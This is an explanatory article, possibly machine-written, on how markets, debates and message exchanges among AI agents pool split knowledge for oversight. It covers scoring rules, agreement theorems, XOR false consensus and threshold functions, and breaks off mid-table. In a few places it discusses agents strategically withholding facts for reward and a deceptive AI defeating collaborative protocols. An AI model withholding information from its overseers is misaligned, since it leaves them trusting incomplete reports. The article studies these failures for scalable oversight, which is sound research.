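# What markets and debates between AI agents can and cannot bring out when knowledge is split among them

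## What does it mean for a market or a debate to pool what many agents know?

Information aggregation means combining what several people or machines separately know into a single estimate. Economists have studied it mostly in markets, where a share price or a set of betting odds can come to reflect facts that no one trader has in full. In AI safety, it appears in proposals for supervising systems whose work a person cannot check directly. An overseer lets several AI agents trade on a question, argue about it in front of a judge, or try to shift a prediction of what a judge will conclude, then takes the price, verdict or prediction as the answer. How far to trust that answer depends on how much of the agents' joint knowledge it reflects. In some cases it provably reflects all of it, but in others the agents end up at even odds on a question they could settle at once by sharing their information.

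These proposals belong to scalable oversight, the search for methods that let a judge supervise systems that know more or can do more than the judge. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) adds that the method must stay reliable even when the judge cannot reproduce the reasoning being assessed.

### Too much to read

Developers have been putting more and more copies of a model to work on the same problem. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) traces this trend across the large AI companies. Together, the copies can produce a great deal of text. In September 2026, the AI company Anthropic published a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that dozens of agents had written in 11 days. They produced about six billion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and 13 million lines of code. Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Safely scaling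 multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, then had 1,000 agents reproduce the proof in 28.7 hours with a third of the tokens. That is still roughly 1.5 billion words, which would take someone reading 250 words a minute as a full-time job about fifty years to read.

Lean, a program that verifies proofs, checked every step of the proof, so nobody had to read it. Most questions have no such program. Suppose an overseer wants to know whether a large body of code is safe to run, or whether a company's records show fraud, and divides the files among a thousand agents. Each agent then holds evidence that the others lack, because it worked on different files. The overseer could ask for summaries, but each agent chooses what to include, and the overseer would have to go back to the files to check that choice.

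Sometimes a question is too big for a person to take in. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) give the examples of the whole internet and a ten-gigapixel picture of the sky. They suggest having the agents show a human only the small parts that matter, which leaves open how the agents pick the right parts.

### Signals and the pooled answer

The smallest useful case has two agents and two bits. In *Computation in a Distributed Information Market*, Feigenbaum, Fortnow and colleagues (2004) give each agent one bit, a 0 or a 1, that the other agent cannot see. This private information is the agent's *signal*. Before seeing their signals, both agents assign a probability of one quarter to each of the four combinations. These shared starting probabilities are the *common prior*. Agents with a common prior can still disagree after seeing their signals, because each updates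 on a different one. The *information structure* is who holds which signal, how likely each combination is, and how the signals determine the answer.

The *pooled answer* is the probability a rational reader would give after seeing every agent's signal. It is 0 or 1 when the signals settle the question, but usually they leave some uncertainty. Suppose a program has an even chance of containing a hidden flaw, and two agents each run an independent test that is right 80% of the time, whether or not the flaw is there. Both tests come back positive. Each agent alone would give the flaw a probability of 0.8, so the average of their estimates is also 0.8. A reader who saw both results would give it a probability of 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94, so pooling is different from averaging. The pooled answer can still be wrong, because both tests may have misfired, but no protocol can do better on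 average with the same evidence.

*Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders* (Ostrovsky, 2012) defines the idea for any number of agents. Its setup has a finite set of possible states of the world, a common prior over them, and a quantity X that depends on the state. Each agent's signal narrows the state down to some subset, and all the signals together single out one state, so the pooled answer is the true value of X. As the agents act, they produce a series of public estimates. *Aggregation* means that this series converges in probability to X, so for any margin of error, the chance that the estimate lies outside it approaches zero as the number of steps grows. This must hold in every state, so a protocol that does well on average but fails badly in one state does not aggregate. More loosely, a protocol aggregates when its final estimate equals the pooled answer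 or comes very close to it.

In a market, agents trade a *security*, a contract whose payoff depends on the answer. If it pays $1 for "yes" and nothing for "no", an agent who gives "yes" a 70% chance values it at 70 cents, which is why an observer can read its price as a probability. A fact is *common knowledge* when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* lists the game theorist Robert Aumann, in 1976, among those who independently defined the term in the 1970s. A publicly announced price is common knowledge. In the simplest models, the rule by which the agents trade is too, and an agent needs it to be in order to infer from the price what the others must have seen.

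### Paying for an honest estimate

An agent needs a reason to report what it believes. A scoring rule is a formula that grades a forecast once the answer is known. The rule is *proper* if an agent expects no other report to score better than its true belief, and *strictly proper* if it expects every other report to score worse.

The quadratic rule gives a forecast y the score −(x − y)², where x is 1 if the answer is "yes" and 0 if it is "no". For an agent who believes "yes" with probability p, the expected penalty is (y − p)² + p(1 − p). The second term does not depend on the forecast, and the first is zero only when y = p, so the agent does best to report p. If the penalty were the plain distance between x and y, an agent who believes 0.7 would do best to report 1. The logarithmic rule gives ln y if the answer is "yes" and ln(1 − y) if it is "no". It is also strictly proper, but it penalizes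 misplaced certainty much more heavily, since a forecast of 0 for something that happens scores minus infinity.

A scoring rule grades each forecaster separately, so a group ends up with one estimate per member. An ordinary betting market produces a single price but needs somebody willing to take the other side of each bet. The economist Robin Hanson designed the market scoring rule to avoid both problems, first in *Combinatorial Information Market Design* and then at greater length in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (2007). A sponsor posts an opening estimate, which any trader may replace with a new one. Once the answer is known, each trader receives the score of their new estimate minus the score of the one it replaced. Under the logarithmic rule, a trader who moves the estimate from 0.5 to 0.8 gains ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.47 if the answer is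 "yes" and loses 0.92 if it is "no". If a second trader then moves it to 0.95 and the answer is "yes", that trader gains 0.17.

The two gains add up to 0.64, the same amount one trader would have earned by moving the estimate from 0.5 to 0.95 in a single step, because the score for the intermediate estimate cancels. The sponsor's bill therefore depends only on the first and last estimates, however many agents trade in between. For a yes-or-no question that opens at 0.5, the bill never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69, in whatever unit of money the sponsor has chosen. Without the sponsor's money, perfectly rational, risk-neutral traders would refuse to bet against each other, since anyone eager to take a bet presumably knows something the other side doesn't.

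### When nobody will learn the answer

A market scoring rule can pay out only after the truth is known. This works for elections, but it is a problem for an overseer when nobody can check the answer. Two other families of protocol use a judge's opinion instead of the truth. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) lists both among the responses to human supervision that is scarce or less capable than the systems it oversees.

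In the version of debate proposed by Irving and colleagues, two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A judge follows the exchange and picks the winner. One agent's win is the other's loss, so each has a motive to expose the other's errors. The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues say needs to be tested in each setting.

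Market making also needs two models, but they do different jobs. In *AI safety via market making* (Hubinger, 2020), one model predicts what a human will think about a question at the end of the process. The other looks for an argument that would move the human's view as far as possible from that prediction. The first model then revises its prediction, the second looks for a new argument, and they repeat this until the predictions stop changing. The overseer reads the settled prediction, which is like a market price that no available news could shift.

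### A market that gets it right

Feigenbaum and colleagues use an even simpler market than Hanson's. In each round, every agent bids what it currently expects the security to pay, and the average of the bids is then announced. The agents are *myopic*, meaning that each treats the current round as if it were the last and does not try to mislead the others. The security pays $1 if at least one of the two bits is 1 (the OR of the bits).

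Suppose the first agent sees a 0 and the second sees a 1. The first agent knows that the OR equals the other bit, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so it bids 0.5. The second agent already knows that the OR is 1 and bids 1. The price is 0.75. The first agent can now infer that the other holds a 1, because if the other held a 0, it would also have bid 0.5 and the price would have been 0.5. In the next round both bid 1. The same reasoning works for every combination of bits.

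| Bits held | Bids in round 1 | Price in round 1 | Price in round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.5 and 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 and 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 |

An overseer who holds no bit can also work out the OR from the price. A price of 0.75 rules out the top and bottom rows, and the OR is 1 in both remaining rows. The overseer never learns which agent held the 1, but aggregation only requires the answer, not the full set of signals. In the top row, the first price of 0.5 shows that both bits are 0, even though it looks like ignorance, and the price drops to 0 a round later. What an overseer can learn from a price depends on what the agents would have bid if they had seen something else.

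Under a logarithmic market scoring rule, the agents reach the same answer one move at a time. The market opens at 0.75, the prior chance that the OR is 1. The first agent, which holds a 0, moves the estimate to 0.5, and the second, which holds a 1, moves it to 1. The first agent loses 0.41 and the second gains 0.69. When the first agent moved, it did not know whether the OR was 1. Had the OR been 0, the same move would have gained it 0.69, so its expected gain from reporting honestly was about 0.14.

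### Three ways to fall short

The OR market worked because the bids depended on the bits, the agents bid honestly, and each could work out from the price what the other had seen. If any of these conditions fails, the final estimate can miss the pooled answer. Each failure needs a different fix. Better incentives don't help agents who cannot do the reasoning, and more capable agents may only get better at withholding what they know.

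*Early rest* means that the protocol settles before the agents' signals have been revealed, even though every agent is honest and reasons perfectly. For example, if we replace the OR with the exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of the two bits is 1, both agents bid 0.5 whatever their signals are, so the price never moves, however many rounds they play.

*Lack of reward* occurs when an agent could bring the estimate closer to the pooled answer by revealing something, but earns more by keeping quiet. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) gives an example. A buyer thinks an event has a 10% chance, and a seller knows two facts. The first fact alone would raise the buyer's estimate to 40%, but both together would raise it only to 20%. The buyer pays according to how much the information seems to improve her forecast under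 the logarithmic rule. If the event happens, the first fact alone has improved her score by ln(0.4/0.1) = 1.39, and both facts together by only 0.69. Averaged over both outcomes using the buyer's updated beliefs, the improvements are about 0.31 and 0.04, so the first fact alone still earns more. The seller therefore reveals the first fact and withholds the second, which leaves the buyer at 40% when the pooled answer is 20%, even though the seller hasn't lied.

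The remaining cause is *limited inference*: the agents' moves reflect their signals, but some agent fails to draw the right conclusion from them. The OR example takes only one easy step of reasoning. In general, the agents in Feigenbaum and colleagues' model must keep track of every combination of bits that the prices so far have not ruled out, and with 30 agents there can be more than a billion combinations at the start. The model does not account for the computation this takes, which the paper lists among its open problems. Real agents can fail with far fewer signals. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, Galanis (2026) had language models trade in groups of three under four information structures. In the hardest, the median market gave the correct outcome a probability of 0.5, although in theory rational traders would have found the answer in all four.

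## When agents keep exchanging estimates, what do they agree on, and when is it right?

Honest, rational agents with a common prior cannot keep disagreeing once their estimates are common knowledge. Economists proved this in steps between 1976 and 1990, and later work showed that agreement comes quickly. These results explain why a price or a conversation settles. Whether it settles on the answer the agents would reach by pooling their information depends on the information structure. It never does when two agents each see one of two fair bits and estimate the XOR of the bits.

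### Why the agents end up agreeing

*Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) shows that if it is common knowledge that one agent, Alice, gives an event probability p and another, Bob, gives it probability q, then p and q are equal. Let C be the set of states that are still possible given everything that is common knowledge. Alice's signal narrows C down further, but her estimate must be p for every signal she could hold within C, or it would not be common knowledge. The event's probability given C is the average of these estimates, so it is also p. The same argument with Bob's signals makes it q. The event has only one probability given C, so p must equal q.

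Aumann's theorem assumes that the agents' estimates are already common knowledge. *We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) describes how a conversation can make them so. Alice announces her estimate, Bob updates on it and announces his, Alice updates on that, and so on. Each announcement either rules out some states or teaches the listener nothing. If the number of states is finite, the announcements eventually stop ruling any out. From then on the estimates are common knowledge, so they are equal.

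Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005), gives an example of how odd such a conversation looks next to a human one. Bob thinks there is a 5% chance that someone will build a useful quantum computer by 2050, and Alice tells him she thinks it is 90%. She should expect his new estimate to be 90% on average, not a compromise between the two numbers. It might be 85% or 95%, depending on what else he knows.

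Traders in a market often see only a price, which combines everyone's estimates. McKelvey and Page (1986) showed that if a suitable summary statistic of the agents' probabilities is common knowledge, the probabilities are all equal. Nielsen, McKelvey, Page and two co-authors extended this in 1990 from the probability of an event to the expected value of any quantity. The average is one such statistic, so the result covers the market of Feigenbaum and colleagues, which announces the average bid.

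If the average of rational agents' estimates is common knowledge, a short argument shows that the estimates are all equal. The covariance of each agent's estimate with the true value equals the estimate's own variance. Because the average is common knowledge, it is constant across the states that are still possible, so its covariance with the true value is zero. The agents' variances must then add up to zero, and since none can be negative, each is zero. Every agent's estimate is therefore constant across those states, and the constant is the same for all of them.

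Agents also agree, at least approximately, under weaker assumptions. *Common p-Belief with Plausibility Measures* (2025) describes a result by Monderer and Samet, later sharpened by Neeman, that replaces common knowledge with common p-belief. This means that everyone assigns the fact a probability of at least p, everyone assigns a probability of at least p to everyone doing so, and so on. The agents' estimates can then differ by at most 1 − p. Yang and Brandenburger (2026), in *Conditional Probability Spaces and the Structure of Agreement*, derive an agreement theorem without assuming a common prior.

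### How long it takes

Aaronson proved that the number of messages Alice and Bob need to reach approximate agreement doesn't grow with how much they know, though he had expected to find that it could take them too long. For their estimates of a quantity between 0 and 1 to be within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ, they need to exchange at most 1/(δε²) messages. For example, a thousand messages are always enough to bring their estimates within 0.1 of each other with probability at least 0.9.

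The proof is easiest to follow from the position of an outside observer who shares the prior and hears every announcement but has no signal. An overseer reading a transcript is in much the same position, though few overseers know the prior. Suppose Alice announces an estimate a. The observer adopts a, because it already reflects all the public information. Bob then combines a with his own signal and announces b, and the observer moves to b. Because b is based on a as well as Bob's signal, the observer's expected squared error falls by exactly the average of (b − a)².

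Every disagreement therefore makes the observer more accurate. If the two estimates differ by more than ε with probability at least δ, the error falls by more than δε². For a quantity between 0 and 1, the error starts at no more than 1/4 and cannot go below 0, so such disagreements can happen at most 1/(4δε²) times. Aaronson's version of the argument tracks the average square of the agents' estimates, which rises as the error falls, and uses a looser upper bound, which gives a limit of 1/(δε²).

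The bound on the number of messages barely depends on how precisely the agents state their estimates. In Aaronson's discretized protocol, an agent compares its estimate with the observer's, which both agents can work out. It announces "high" if its own estimate is larger by more than ε/4, "low" if it is smaller by more than ε/4, and "medium" otherwise. The number of messages is still of order 1/(δε²), although the constant in the proof is in the thousands. When N agents pass messages around a network, the number is of order Nd²/(δε²), where d is the largest number of steps between any two of them.

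How quickly agents agree does not measure how much they learn. Aaronson constructed a question on which each announcement settles one disagreement and opens another, so agents who state their exact estimates need almost 1/ε² messages to agree. On the same question, agents who add noise to what they reveal agree after two short messages, because they tell each other less.

### The XOR, where agreement comes first and nothing follows

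The market on the XOR of two fair bits stayed at 0.5, and exchanging estimates also leaves Alice and Bob at 0.5. If Alice holds a 0, the XOR equals Bob's bit, and if she holds a 1, it is the opposite of Bob's bit. Since Bob's bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, her estimate is 0.5 either way. Bob's is 0.5 for the same reason, so they agree from the start and neither learns anything from the other's estimate.

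The observer's squared error is (0.5)², or 1/4, at the start, and it is still 1/4 after a million rounds. An observer who saw both bits would have an error of 0. The exchange is stuck because, by the proof of the agreement theorem, the error falls only when the agents disagree, and here they never do. This is a pure case of early rest, since every assumption of Aumann's theorem holds. Kong and Schoenebeck (2022), in *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets*, call this outcome a false consensus.

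Parity extends the example to any number of agents. Give each of n agents one fair bit and ask whether the number of 1s is odd. If all but one of them share their bits with each other, they still put the probability at 0.5, because the missing bit decides the answer. The squared error of their estimate stays at 1/4 until the last agent joins, then drops to 0. An overseer who tested information sharing on only a few of the agents would therefore find no benefit.

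A slight bias in the bits breaks this exact symmetry, but that helps only if the agents state their estimates precisely and trust small differences. Suppose each bit is 1 with probability 0.51. Alice then puts the probability that the XOR is 1 at 0.51 if she holds a 0 and at 0.49 if she holds a 1, so Bob can infer her bit from her estimate and announce the right answer at once. In Aaronson's discretized protocol with ε set to 0.1, however, Alice says "medium" whichever bit she holds, and both agents stay near 0.5. The difference shrinks as more agents hold bits. With ten agents whose bits are each 1 with probability 0.6, one agent's estimate differs from 0.5 by about 0.00000026.

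A question can contain parities and still be easy if each step has a visible effect. In *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026) study what they call chained parity. In a three-bit version, Alice holds the first and third bits and Bob holds the second. Each bit is +1 or −1. The chance that the answer is "yes" starts at 0.5 and moves up or down by 0.20 depending on the first bit, by 0.15 depending on the product of the first two, and by 0.10 depending on the product of all three.

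Suppose the bits are +1, −1 and +1. Alice cannot predict any product that involves Bob's bit, so she announces 0.70. Bob infers that her first bit is +1, multiplies it by his own and announces 0.55. Alice then works out Bob's bit and announces 0.45, which is the pooled answer. Averaged over all possible bits, the observer's squared error exceeds the pooled answer's by 0.0725 before any announcement, and by 0.0325, 0.01 and 0 after the first, second and third. Three-bit parity is the extreme case in which the first two shifts are zero, so neither agent's announcement reveals anything the other can use.

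The same agents fail if they announce only which answer they think more likely. Alice says "yes". Bob would say "yes" with either bit, because his estimate would be 0.85 or 0.55. Alice therefore learns nothing from him and keeps saying "yes" even when their pooled information favors "no", which happens for a quarter of the possible combinations of bits. Shi and colleagues also trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, on a five-round version. The networks that exchanged probabilities reached the theoretical optimum, while those that exchanged only actions stalled below it.

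Agreement about what to do can be a misleading sign of quality. In *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening*, Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues (2026) construct problems on which two agents immediately agree on an action, although their expected reward shrinks exponentially with the number of bits that a perfect conversation would take. They also distinguish passing agreement from *lasting* agreement, after which the agreed action never changes. Lasting agreement guarantees a minimum reward, but on some problems where each agent has n possible signals, reaching it takes a number of rounds proportional to n, even though an agent could send its signal outright in about log n bits.

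### When agreement implies accuracy

The XOR differs from the questions on which talking works in how learning one signal affects the value of the other. Two signals are *substitutes* if learning one makes the other less valuable, and *complements* if they are worth more together than the sum of their separate values. In *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021) found that if signals satisfy a form of substitutability, agents who agree must also be close to the pooled answer.

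As Alice and Bob talk, the observer rules out some of the signals each might hold. What remains is a set S of possible signals for Alice and a set T for Bob, which together form a *rectangle*. Let Y be the true answer. Within a given rectangle, let o be the observer's estimate, a Alice's, b Bob's and p the pooled answer. The *rectangle substitutes* condition requires that, for every S and T,

E[(Y − b)²] − E[(Y − p)²] ≤ E[(Y − o)²] − E[(Y − a)²],

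where E stands for the average over the signals in the rectangle. The left side is how much Alice's signal would reduce Bob's error. The right side is how much it would reduce the observer's. So Alice's signal must never be worth more to somebody who already has Bob's signal than to somebody who has neither.

The XOR violates this as much as possible. Alice's bit would reduce Bob's error from 1/4 to 0, so the left side is 1/4, but it would leave the observer's error at 1/4, so the right side is 0.

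Frongillo and colleagues prove that, under rectangle substitutes, agents who nearly agree are also close to the pooled answer, whichever protocol they used. Alice and Bob ε-agree if a quarter of the average squared difference between their estimates is at most ε, and an agent is ε-accurate if its estimate's average squared distance from the pooled answer is at most ε. Under this condition, any protocol that leaves the agents in ε-agreement also leaves them 10ε^(1/3)-accurate.

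The argument starts by dividing the range from 0 to 1 into N short intervals. If the agents nearly agree, their estimates usually fall into the same interval, so telling Bob which interval Alice's estimate is in would hardly change his estimate. Once that interval is known, the rest of her signal is worth very little to the observer, because it can move the observer's estimate only within the interval. By the substitutes condition, it is worth no more to Bob than to the observer. Alice's whole signal is therefore worth little to Bob, so he is already close to the pooled answer.

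The contribution from telling Bob the interval grows with N, while the contribution from telling him the rest shrinks as the intervals get shorter. If the average squared gap is ε, the first is at most 2N√ε and the second is at most 4/N². Setting N to about ε^(−1/6) balances them and gives a total of 6ε^(1/3). The constant rises to 10 because the definition of ε-agreement includes a factor of a quarter.

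The guarantee is loose, partly because it covers every protocol, including those that produce agreement while revealing almost nothing. Ignoring the signals gives an average squared distance from the pooled answer of at most 1/4, so the theorem improves on that only if ε is below about 0.000016. The agents' estimates must then typically lie within 0.8 percentage points of each other. Under the same condition, the guarantee is much stronger if both agents honestly announce their first estimates, rounded to the nearest 0.01. Each then ends up with an average squared distance from the pooled answer of at most 0.0001.

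If the inequality fails by at most δ on average, however the signals are divided into rectangles, the theorem still holds with δ added to the bound. For the XOR, δ is 1/4 and the agents agree perfectly, so the bound equals their error. The rectangle substitutes condition also rules out a possibility Aaronson noted, in which agents nearly agree for many rounds and then suddenly disagree sharply. Under this condition, agents who nearly agree are near the pooled answer, and further messages only bring them closer to it on average, so they stay in rough agreement.

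Rectangle substitutes are sufficient for accuracy but not necessary. For example, the agents had no trouble working out the OR of two fair bits. Alice's bit reduces the observer's error from 0.1875 to 0.125, a gain of 0.0625, but it reduces Bob's error from 0.125 to 0, a gain of 0.125, so the bits are complements by this measure. The exchange still succeeds because each agent's estimate reveals its bit.

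### A shared clue that hides the missing piece

If we require the inequality only at the start, and not on the smaller rectangles, agreement can still fail. Frongillo and colleagues call this weaker condition *weak substitutes* and give an example of such a failure.

Two agents see the result of a fair coin flip, and each also gets a private bit. The two bits match 90% of the time after heads and differ 90% of the time after tails. The answer is the XOR of the bits, so it is 1 with probability 10% after heads and 90% after tails.

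At the start, either agent's signal reduces the observer's squared error from 0.25 to 0.09, because it includes the coin. The other agent's signal then removes the remaining 0.09, which is less than the first signal removed, as weak substitutes require. But both agents already know the coin, and after heads each of them says 10% whatever their own bit is. They agree exactly and their estimates reveal nothing more, even though their two bits together would determine whether the answer is 0 or 1. Once the coin is public, the remaining bits form a slightly lopsided XOR, in which one bit alone does not reduce the error and both together reduce it by 0.09.

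This example is more worrying for an overseer than the plain XOR, where a price stuck at 0.5 at least looks uninformed. Here the agents settle on a confident 10%, and that estimate is well calibrated, since over many repetitions the answer is 1 in a tenth of the cases where they say 10%. Suppose a thousand agents review a company's accounts, and all of them can see a clean audit opinion. They may all report a low chance of fraud even when two ledger entries would together prove it, because a different agent holds each entry and neither entry looks suspicious by itself.

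### Signals that are independent given the answer

Kong and Schoenebeck give a simpler condition, which is that the agents' signals are independent once the answer is fixed. The two tests for a hidden flaw meet it, since whether one misfires has no bearing on whether the other does. Once the first agent announces its estimate, the second can infer the test result behind it and announce the pooled answer. Under this condition, agents who announce their exact beliefs agree completely after one round.

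The proof measures a signal's value by its mutual information with the answer, which is the average number of bits of uncertainty about the answer that the signal removes. A yes-or-no question that starts at even odds has one bit of uncertainty. *Interaction information* is how much Alice's and Bob's signals reveal about each other, minus how much they reveal about each other when the answer is already known. It also equals the value of Alice's signal on its own minus its value to somebody who already has Bob's. A positive result means the signals overlap, and a negative one means each makes the other more informative.

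In the XOR example, the two bits are independent, but once the answer is known, each bit determines the other. The interaction information is therefore 0 − 1 = −1 bit. When signals are independent given the answer, the subtracted term is zero, so the interaction information can't be negative. The table lists the values for the examples so far.

| Information structure | Value of Alice's signal alone (bits) | Value to someone who has Bob's (bits) | Interaction information (bits) | Do exact estimates reach the pooled answer? |
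|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent 80% tests | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.10 | Yes |
| OR of two fair bits | 0.31 | 0.50 | −0.19 | Yes |
| XOR of two fair bits | 0 | 1 | −1 | No |
| Coin and bits, at the start | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.06 | No |
| Coin and bits, once the coin is public | 0 | 0.47 | −0.47 | No |

Whether the signals start as substitutes or complements does not determine the outcome, as the OR and coin examples both show. Independence given the answer works because announcements preserve it. They rule out some of Alice's possible signals and some of Bob's, but the remaining signals are still independent given the answer, so they never become complements during the conversation.

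The proof of Kong and Schoenebeck's theorem is then short. Suppose n agents have talked until no one's signal would add more than ε bits to what is already public. Overlapping signals together add at most the sum of what each would add alone, so all the remaining private information would add at most nε bits. This bound fails in the XOR, where each agent's signal alone adds zero bits to what is public but the two together add one.

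Requiring signals to be independent given the answer excludes many harmless cases. If two agents hold copies of the same imperfect test result, their signals are not independent in this sense, yet they agree at once and their estimate uses all the information they have. Frongillo and colleagues' condition allows for copies. Independence also fails in ordinary cases that may or may not be harmful, such as when two reviewers rely on the same faulty documentation. It also fails whenever one agent's evidence determines how to interpret another's. In a market, whether signals are substitutes also affects whether traders gain by revealing them early.

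### Agents that are only calibrated

All of these theorems assume agents that can update perfectly on a common prior. Aaronson showed that agents with limited computing power can imitate a conversation between such agents so well that even a referee with unlimited computing power could hardly tell the difference. The computation this takes does not grow with how much the agents know, but it grows exponentially in 1/(δ³ε⁶), which makes the exponent on the order of a billion when ε and δ are both 0.1.

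*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces perfect rationality with *conversation calibration*, a condition that agents can learn to meet from experience. For example, a doctor and a model might discuss one patient a day and learn the outcome afterwards. Across all the days when the doctor said 40% and the model then replied 60%, the outcome must have occurred 60% of the time. The doctor must meet the same standard when replying to the model. Neither needs a prior, and each has to account only for the latest pair of estimates, not the whole conversation.

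This is enough for Aaronson's bound. Over a long enough run of days, the two parties come within ε of each other after at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds on all but a fraction δ of the days. If they exchange recommended actions instead of numbers, 1/(εδ) rounds suffice, where ε now measures how much either would lose by following the other's advice. More than two parties can take part without any of them having to speak more often.

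The XOR example satisfies conversation calibration perfectly, because both parties say 0.5 every day and the answer is 1 on half of the days. They also agree from their first exchange. Conversation calibration keeps each party's estimates in line with how often the answer is 1, but it does not ensure that those estimates reveal the parties' bits.

*Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) studies accuracy. Its target is the best rule in some chosen class of joint rules, which see both parties' data. This is a more modest target than the pooled answer. Each party also has its own class of rules, which see only that party's data. The crucial assumption, called *weak learning*, is that for every possible distribution of cases, if some joint rule beats the best constant guess, then some rule of Alice's or Bob's also beats that guess, though possibly by a much smaller margin.

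The parties must also learn well enough that neither could improve by applying one of its own rules to the days when a given pair of estimates came up. If both conditions hold, the final predictions do as well in the long run as the best joint rule. The reasoning resembles boosting, a machine learning technique that builds an accurate predictor out of many weak ones. As long as the joint rule still has an advantage on some group of days, one of the parties can find part of that advantage alone, and the conversation continues.

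Linear rules, which are weighted sums of the inputs, satisfy the condition if their weights are bounded. A small example shows how much this permits. Let the answer be +1 or −1. Alice sees a random number, +½ or −½, that is independent of the answer, so on her own she can only guess. Bob sees Alice's number plus half the answer. If he sees 1 or −1, he knows the answer, but half the time he sees 0 and can only guess.

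Combining their first predictions cannot fix this, because Alice's is the same every day. But when Bob says he has no idea, Alice can work out that his number is 0 and then get the answer from her own number. Alice's number is useful only alongside Bob's, so these signals are not substitutes, yet a two-way exchange recovers everything. Collina and colleagues prove that weak learning is strictly less demanding than their version of the substitutes condition.

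The XOR example does not meet this condition. If the bits are written as +1 and −1, the answer is their product. When the joint class contains the rule "multiply the two inputs", that rule is always right, but no rule that sees only one bit beats a constant guess. Collina and colleagues show that whenever the condition fails, there are cases where neither party can improve its predictions but a joint rule still does better.

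Two perfect Bayesians have a guarantee that holds for every prior, including the XOR. After K messages, they do at least as well as the best linear rule with bounded weights on their pooled data, up to an error that shrinks like K^(−1/6). Halving that error takes 64 times as many messages. But for the XOR, the best linear rule always predicts 0.5, so the agents meet the guarantee without learning anything. An overseer who relies on the guarantee has to know that a linear rule would be good enough, which is hard to judge without seeing the data.

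Some alignment proposals share these limits. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) proves that a user does nearly as well as possible, but its main result assumes that the user's information and the AI's are substitutes for predicting what the user wants. The protocols in *Collaborative Prediction* also assume that both parties take part honestly, and the paper lists resistance to a deceptive AI as future work.

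The XOR is hard only for agents limited to stating estimates. If each agent sends its bit instead, two bits are enough to settle the question. Bedaywi and colleagues show that substitutes and weak learning each imply that some short conversation gets close to any achievable reward. They then assume only that such a conversation exists, which also covers the XOR. Their algorithm finds a protocol that comes close to the same reward, though it may use exponentially more bits than the shortest one. The algorithm needs a complete description of the information structure and assumes that all the agents want the same thing.

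## Which questions can a market always answer, however the knowledge is spread?

Traders in a market can only state estimates, so the price of a security on the XOR of two fair bits stays at 0.5, while the price of one on their OR reaches the answer in two rounds. Both examples assume a prior in which all four combinations of bits are equally likely. An overseer seldom knows the prior, so they want to know which questions a market gets right under every prior. An exact test exists for simple markets, and economists have a similar one for signals of any kind and traders who plan ahead.

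### Questions that work like a weighted vote

Feigenbaum and colleagues found the test for their market, which announces the average bid, with n traders who hold one bit each. The price of a yes/no security reaches the true value under every prior exactly when the answer is a *weighted threshold function* of the bits. This means that there are fixed weights w₁ to wₙ and a cutoff t such that the answer is "yes" when

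w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ ≥ t

and "no" otherwise, where xᵢ is trader i's bit.

"Is at least one bit 1?" fits this form, with every weight and the cutoff set to 1. Raising the cutoff to n turns it into "Are all the bits 1?", and a cutoff just above n/2 gives a majority vote. The XOR of two bits does not fit. Since 0 and 0 give "no", the cutoff must be above zero. Since a single 1 gives "yes", each bit's weight must reach the cutoff by itself. The two weights together then exceed the cutoff, so 1 and 1 would give "yes", but the XOR of 1 and 1 is "no".

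Of the 16 yes/no functions of two bits, only XOR and its opposite fail the test. With three bits, 104 of 256 pass, and with four, only 1,882 of 65,536 do. Most possible questions are therefore unsafe, but some that an overseer would naturally ask, such as whether any file contains a flaw, are safe.

The proof that a market can always compute threshold functions starts from the agreement results, which show that the price eventually settles at some value p and that each trader's estimate is then also p. If p is 0 or 1, it must be correct, because prices set by honest traders never rule out the true combination of bits.

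Suppose instead that p lies strictly between 0 and 1. Given the public information, each trader's bit is then independent of the answer, so it is as likely to be 1 in the remaining "yes" cases as in the remaining "no" cases. The weighted sum of the bits therefore has the same average in both. But the sum is at least t in every "yes" case and below t in every "no" case, so the averages cannot be equal. This contradiction shows that the price cannot settle strictly between 0 and 1.

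The argument works because a weighted sum adds each bit's contribution separately. If no single bit is related to the answer, the average of the sum is the same whatever the answer is. The answer to an XOR, by contrast, depends entirely on the interaction between bits.

### Building a prior that defeats the market

For every other yes/no function, Feigenbaum and colleagues construct a prior under which the market fails. Each combination of n bits corresponds to a corner of an n-dimensional cube. For a threshold function, a flat surface can separate the "yes" corners from the "no" corners. The *convex hull* of a set of corners is the set of all their weighted averages. If no flat surface separates the two sets, their convex hulls overlap.

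Any point in the overlap gives a bad prior. The point is a weighted average of "yes" corners and also of "no" corners. Under this prior, "yes" and "no" are equally likely, and given the answer, each corner of that type has probability equal to its weight in the average. The point's first coordinate is then the chance that the first trader holds a 1, whichever the answer is, and the same holds for the other traders. No bit is informative by itself, so everyone bids 0.5 and the price never moves.

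For example, suppose the question is whether exactly two of three bits are 1. The "yes" corners are 110, 101 and 011, and with a weight of 1/3 each, their average is (2/3, 2/3, 2/3). Two of the "no" corners, 111 and 000, have the same average with weights of 2/3 and 1/3. Halving all five weights gives the prior.

| Bits | Answer | Probability |
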